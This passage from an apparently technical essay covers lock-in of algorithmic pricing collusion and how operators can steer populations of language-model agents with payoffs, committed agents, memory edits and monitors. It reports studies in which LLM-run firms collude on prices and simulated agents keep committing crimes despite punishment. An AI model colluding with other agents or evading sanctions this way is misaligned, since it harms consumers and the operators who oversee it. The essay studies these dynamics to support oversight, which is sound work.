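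Those estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose they all start at zero and every firm happens to charge the high price throughout the exploration phase. The estimate for the high price rises, while the estimates for undercutting stay at zero because no firm has tried it. *Learning to Charge More* proves that this has a positive probability. For two firms with 15 prices, the proven lower bound is at most 1 in 50,625, because both firms have to pick the high price at random in each of the first two periods. Many other sequences could also lead to lock-in, so the bound doesn't indicate how often lock-in happens.

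The same argument applies to the competitive price, as long as firms earn some profit there. Identical firms that start with identical estimates can therefore lock in to high or competitive prices depending on what they happen to try first. In this case early behaviour determines the regime, so knowing the algorithm would not be enough to predict it.

#### A lead too large for the remaining learning

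The auditor doesn't need to wait for the deadline. One update can change an estimate by at most the learning rate times κ. If the initial estimates are no higher than the largest possible long-run value, and all firms have the same discount factor,

κ = 2 × (largest possible profit) / (1 − γ).

Adding up the learning rates for the remaining exploration periods and multiplying by κ gives R, the most that any estimate can still change before the deadline. The high price is certain to win if, for every firm,

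- its lead over every other price is more than 2R in every situation, and
- after a period in which everyone charged it, the estimate for every other price is at least R below π/(1 − γ).

In one example, two firms choose among three prices, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a largest possible profit of 1, so κ is 4. Each firm earns 0.8 per period when both charge the high price, which is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.5) = 1.6 in the long run. The learning rate is 0.01 and ten periods of exploration remain, so R is 4 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.4. Both firms rate the high price at 1.5 and the other two at 0.6 in every situation. The high price therefore leads by 0.9, which is more than 2R = 0.8. The estimates for the other two prices can rise to at most 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, which is below 1.6. Both conditions hold, so exploration in the last ten periods cannot change the outcome.

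An observer would see little sign of this in the prices. At a temperature of 1, each firm still charges the high price only 55% of the time, so both charge it together in about 30% of periods, even though ten periods later they will both charge it permanently.

The firms will also be making a mistake. Suppose a firm can earn 1 by undercutting a rival that charges the high price. Both firms then return to the high price, since they rate it highest in every situation. Undercutting once is therefore worth 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.8, more than the 1.6 from never undercutting, but the firms rate undercutting at 0.6. This collusion is spurious, and an auditor who forced a price cut and looked for punishment would find none.

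The test can pass only near the end of exploration. No lead can exceed the largest possible long-run value, so the remaining learning rates must add up to less than one quarter. With a learning rate of 0.01, the test can pass only in the last 24 periods of exploration, and with a rate of 0.15, only in the last one. The 2R requirement is stricter than necessary. A firm updates only one estimate per period, so the gap between two estimates can shrink by at most R in total. If the test required a lead of more than R instead, it could pass within the last 49 periods at a rate of 0.01 and the last three at 0.15.

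#### What the auditor must be able to see

To apply the test, an auditor needs access to

- every firm's estimate for every price in every situation, which means 3,375 numbers per firm for two firms with 15 prices;
- the learning rates for the rest of the exploration phase, and the date on which it ends;
- each firm's discount factor, its profit at the high price and the largest profit that any firm could earn.

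The test requires access to every firm, because a single firm that rates another price as better can move the market away from the high price. A regulator who sees only prices can't apply the test.

It also fails for firms that never stop exploring, because their remaining learning has no limit and so no lead is large enough. When exploration fades gradually, as in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, it ends after a finite time, and the conditions at the deadline apply from that point on. But nobody knows when that will be, so the auditor can't calculate R beforehand.

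Language-model agents lack the table of estimates that the test relies on, and they can keep changing for as long as they record new experiences. In the naming game, five new interactions replace everything an agent remembers, so there is always more learning to come. An operator could end the learning by freezing the agents' memories and weights on a set date. A comparable proof would then need a limit on how much the interactions remaining before that date could change each agent's choices. The tables of choice probabilities for every memory state would be a natural place to look for that limit.

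## What an intervention must do before a regime locks in

An operator who expects a harmful regime has to decide how strongly to intervene and when. One view is that small early adjustments, such as a slightly higher reward for good behaviour, can steer a population. Another is that an intervention has almost no effect unless it moves the population into another basin of attraction. If so, a series of cautious adjustments could use up the time before lock-in and achieve nothing.

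### Twenty agents and sixteen positions

The most direct support for the second view comes from an experiment by Qian. In each run, 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions in a line, numbered 0 to 15. Their prompts told them what each position paid and where their neighbours were. The payment had three parts:

- a reward that was zero at position 0, rose steadily to a peak at position 12 and fell beyond it
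- a bonus at position 0, which stood for the behaviour that an overseer wants
- a dividend of one point for sharing a position with neighbours.

Qian combined three sizes of reward with three sizes of bonus and ran each combination with eight random seeds, for 72 runs. Each run lasted 18 rounds, and Qian measured the agents' positions over the last 12.

The agents gathered closely together in every run. The variance of their positions would be about 21 if they spread out evenly, but its median was zero and it never exceeded 4.85. Where they gathered depended on how the bonus compared with the peak reward:

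| Bonus | Peak reward | Bonus divided by peak reward | Average position | Runs that ended near position 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 0.08 | 12.0 | 0 of 8 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.24 | 11.9 | 0 of 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 0 of 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 10.2 | 1 of 8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 0.71 | 10.6 | 1 of 8 |
| 18 | 24 | 0.75 | 10.6 | 1 of 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 8 of 8 |
| 18 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 0 | 8 of 8 |
| 18 | 3 | 6.0 | 0 | 8 of 8 |

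Tripling the ratio from 0.25 to 0.75 changed the outcome of only one run in eight. At a ratio of 2, every agent in every run stayed at position 0 throughout the measured rounds. Qian places the step between these outcomes at the point where the bonus equals the peak reward. The data fit that but can't confirm it, because no run had a ratio between 0.77 and 2.

Just below the step, runs with identical incentives ended differently depending on the seed. The same seed produced the exception in all three rows, so something the seed fixed at the start probably favoured position 0. But the run with that seed ended at position 12 when Qian raised the bonus from 6 to 6.5, so the model's own randomness also affects the outcome.

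The payoffs create part of the step. No position between 0 and 12 is the best choice for an agent on its own, so even a single perfectly rational agent would jump between the two. The three exceptional runs are better evidence of separate basins than the step is, because those populations settled at position 0 even though position 12 had the higher payoff.

#### Raising one incentive or lowering the other

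Qian also compared two ways of improving a population that, with a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, mostly ended at the wrong position. Raising the bonus by 0.5 left all eight runs on the reward side, while lowering the reward setting by 0.5 moved all eight to position 0.

The two changes were very unequal in size, so the results don't show that removing a bad incentive works better than adding a good one. The peak reward is 12 times the reward setting, so lowering the setting cut the peak by 6 points, from 8.4 to 2.4, while the other change raised the bonus by only half a point. Raising the bonus by 6 points would also have put it above the peak reward. Qian labels the comparison exploratory, and the formal test of it was inconclusive.

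The experiment was mainly meant to test a scaling law that predicts a population's average distance from the target grows in proportion to V·g/γ, where V is the variance of positions, g the reward setting and γ the bonus. The law applies only if agents stay spread out, and they did not in any of the nine combinations, so the experiment neither confirmed nor refuted the law. In an earlier attempt with a much smaller model, the agents stayed scattered almost at random, as if they couldn't read the incentives.

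Qian fixed the predictions and decision rules in advance and published every result, which makes the data more trustworthy than most. But this is one author's study of one model in one stylised game. The runs were also too short to tell whether the three exceptional populations would have stayed at position 0. Most importantly for an operator, Qian set the incentives at the start of each run and never changed them, so the experiment shows where new populations go but not what it takes to move one that has settled.

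### When a small push is enough

Agents that each respond smoothly can still produce a jump as a group. Suppose that an agent adopts a desired behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = h + J · (2x − 1).

Here x is the share of the population that already behaves this way, h is the strength of an incentive and J is the strength of imitation. If J is 2 or less, the population has one resting point. If J is larger, it has two as long as the incentive is small. The table shows where a large population settles as an operator slowly raises the incentive:

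| Incentive h | Weak imitation (J = 1) | Strong imitation (J = 3), starting low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 68% | 18% |
| 0.42 | 69% | 96% |

If the operator then removes the incentive, the first population drifts back to 50% but the second stays at 93%. A small intervention helps a little when imitation is weak, for as long as it continues. With strong imitation, the intervention has to be big enough to push the population across the threshold, but the operator can then stop it.

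Networks of language-model agents can respond either gradually or with a jump. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. On a sparse network, with two contacts per agent on average, the final reach of three of the four posts grew smoothly with the number of initial sharers. With five contacts on average, their reach jumped. The fourth post, which supported gun ownership, jumped even on the sparse network, from 1.6% of agents at the start to about 73%.

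Baumann and Starnini could predict these jumps by questioning single agents, but only if they accounted for how many contacts an agent had. An agent with ten contacts almost never shared a post that two of them had shared. When an agent had 100 contacts and 20 of them had shared a post, the probability that the agent shared it too was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

Such predictions fail if they leave out a factor that affects the outcome. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) studied groups of 32 agents that discussed whether a claim was true. Measurements on single agents implied that a wrong consensus would become impossible once agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. In 1,414 test discussions, the correct side won less than half the time, whatever share of agents started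 out correct. A claim's wording tilts an agent's answer before the agent reads any messages, and the test claims tilted answers differently from the claims used for calibration. The model behind the prediction reproduced the results when it used each claim's own tilt. An operator who plans a push from a calculated threshold should therefore measure that threshold on the actual task.

### Taxes, fines and mediators

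Several experiments have found partial improvements, which seem to support gradual steering. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had pairs of firms run by language models choose how much of two products to make. Without rules, the firms often divided the market, each specialising in one product. Banning collusion in the prompt made no reliable difference. A system of warnings, escalating fines and suspensions cut average collusion from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale of 0 to 4, and severe cases from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

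A partial fall in the average may mean that some markets switched to competition while others stayed collusive, rather than that each market improved a little. Strong or severe collusion still occurred in 24% of runs. The intervention wasn't small, as the fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits.

A better test would vary the size of an intervention. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) did this with a tax that made agents bear none, a quarter or all of the cost their choices imposed on others. The equilibrium moved from selfish to balanced to altruistic behaviour. Without the tax, a mixed economy of farming and fishing collapsed into a single activity, so the improvement depended on keeping the tax. But these equilibria were calculated, and a running population might not follow them smoothly. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a search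 over small changes to tax rates found a schedule that raised simulated welfare by 114% over the US baseline, which suggests small changes had useful effects there.

Theory also supports gradual steering in some games. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) describes a scheme by the economist William Sandholm for congested roads. The planner charges drivers for the delay they currently cause others and updates the charge as traffic changes. Traffic eventually reaches the best overall pattern. This suits congestion because drivers avoid crowded roads, whereas agents are drawn to popular conventions. Gradual charges may therefore work for agents that compete for computing time but fail for agents that have settled on a bad message format.

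By contrast, *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) reports preliminary results in which heavier punishment produced a complete shift to cooperative strategies. The evidence supports both kinds of response. An operator who doesn't know which to expect should try interventions of several sizes before concluding from a small one's failure that the whole approach is wrong.

### What each lever does

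| Lever | Effect on a bad transient | Effect on a good transient | Can it change the destination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change payoffs | Shortens it if agents respond to the new payoffs | Prolongs it if leaving becomes costlier | Yes, if the change crosses a threshold |
| Change exploration | More exploration usually shortens it, with exceptions | Less exploration usually prolongs it | Yes, if it removes a basin |
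| Add committed agents | Shortens it above the critical mass | Prolongs it if they defend the good pattern | Yes, sometimes to an unintended one |
| Alter links | Can speed or block the spread of an alternative | Can isolate agents that would disrupt it | Yes |
| Reset memories | Ends it if memory sustains it | Ends it too | Only if the population restarts in another basin |
| Stagger a rollout | Often prolongs it | Often prolongs it | Only if the new agents reach a critical mass |

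Populations that behave alike can need different interventions. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) found that populations with similar levels of cooperation relied on different combinations of shared expectations, adaptation and partner choice, and responded differently when adversarial agents arrived.

Changing payoffs works only if agents respond to them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the simulated town of *Emergence World* with Grok agents and compared blocking crimes with punishing them. Blocking stopped all 341 attempted crimes across 18 runs. Punishment didn't deter the agents that received it, and they typically offended again after about an hour of simulated time. One agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one of the studies, so the punishment result is weak evidence about agents in general. The researchers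 also helped design the blocking system, although they registered their plans in advance and published all their runs.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents contributed slightly less to a shared fund when they could punish others, whereas people contribute about twelve tokens more. A penalty that works on people may therefore not work on language models. Blocking an action avoids this problem because it makes some states of the system unreachable, however the agents respond to penalties.

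Exploration can break up a pattern that agents keep confirming for one another. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies for high prices. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a competitor that set prices at random had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for such a market. More exploration can also backfire, as when Xu and Zhao's memoryless firms kept restoring inflated estimates for low prices.

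Committed agents can move a population or hold it in place, but the number needed varies greatly, as the naming-game experiments showed. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues calculated the critical mass of committed agents for many pairs of conventions in large populations. For one pair in DeepSeek populations, the critical mass was 3% in one direction and over 63% in the other. Moving a population through a third convention sometimes required fewer committed agents in total than moving it directly, but this was true of fewer than 10% of two-step routes.

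The committed agents can often leave before the change is complete. When three conventions were available, leaving early shortened their work in 66% to 84% of cases. But in 3% to 13% of cases, they left too early and the third convention took over. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when 80 committed agents argued with 200 language models that played Reddit users. The committed agents shifted final opinion by one percentage point when they left after 10 steps and by 5.5 points when they left after 30.

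Altering links changes which agents influence one another. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market in which 18 agents traded for 200 rounds while up to 16 cheats joined in stages. Honest agents earned 12% more in total when they could cut links to cheats than when they could only talk. Compared with talk alone, they earned 29% more when they could hand a trade to a neutral mediator, which made cheating impossible, and 43% less when agents could pay to punish cheats. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, and the mediator's advantage appeared before any cheats arrived.

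Memory resets destroy good patterns along with bad ones. They also leave the model's own tendencies intact, so a population may return to the same pattern. Editing memories is more selective. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), all 84 populations of ten agents had established a convention before the experimenters put conflicting records into some agents' memories. The records disturbed the conventions to varying degrees, depending on their position in the memory. The experiment showed that such edits can disrupt a convention temporarily, but not that they can establish a different one.

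A staggered rollout protects the existing pattern, just as replacing agents one at a time would in the naming game. If the pattern is bad, replacing everyone at once or converting whole clusters of neighbours gives the alternative a better chance. Even a small pilot can do harm. If 5% of agents in the DeepSeek population had fixed instructions to use a new convention, they would tip the whole population when promoting one convention but have little effect when promoting the other.

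### Acting now or waiting for evidence

Early intervention takes little effort because a new population is often close to the boundary between basins. Suppose 490 of 1,000 agents start with the good convention, with the strong imitation described above and no incentive. An operator could restore the balance at the start by converting about 10 agents. If each agent reconsiders about once a round, the operator would need to convert about 70 after four rounds, 300 after eight, and 430 once the population has settled.

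But early on, the operator also knows least about where the population is going. The following costs are invented to illustrate the choice:

- Intervening today costs $10,000 and always works, but may be unnecessary.
- Intervening in a week costs $40,000.
- A harmful regime that locks in costs $200,000.
- By next week, a monitor will have raised an alarm in 80% of populations heading for harm and in 10% of the others.

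If p is the probability that the population will end in the harmful regime without help, waiting for the alarm has an expected cost, in thousands of dollars, of

p · (0.8 · 40 + 0.2 · 200) + (1 − p) · 0.1 · 40 = 4 + 68p.

This equals the $10,000 cost of acting today when p is 6/68, or about 9%.

| Probability of harm | Act today | Wait for the alarm | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10,000 | $5,400 | $4,000 |
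| 5% | $10,000 | $7,400 | $10,000 |
| 20% | $10,000 | $17,600 | $40,000 |

With these numbers, waiting for the alarm is cheapest only when the probability is between 3% and 9%. A perfect monitor would raise the upper limit to 25%. If intervening after a week's delay cost $100,000, waiting would never be cheapest. That delay is realistic because the monitor described earlier needed nearly eight days to detect a new regime at one round an hour.

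If 5% of unnecessary interventions push a healthy population into the harmful regime, the break-even probability rises from 9% to about 19%, because acting today exposes every healthy population to this risk, while waiting exposes only those with false alarms.

The probability must refer to harm that would last, not to harm that is visible now. Suppose that a conflict among agents would be harmful only if it continued for another week, and that its remaining lifetime is memoryless. If such conflicts last two days on average, this one has a 3% chance of continuing that long, and intervention is hardly worthwhile. If they last a month on average, the same conflict has a 79% chance of continuing that long, and the operator should act at once.

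Operators of AI agents can sometimes get better evidence without waiting, by saving the population's state and trying the intervention on copies that run faster than the deployment. They would need many copies, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues found large differences between runs with identical rules. If five of ten untreated copies ended badly and only one of ten treated copies did, a gap that large in the treatment's favour would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

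The copies must also run long enough for differences between interventions to appear. In the evolutionary model in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), different punishment policies produced nearly the same level of cooperation for about 20,000 steps before their effects diverged. An operator who stopped the trial before then might reject a policy that works.
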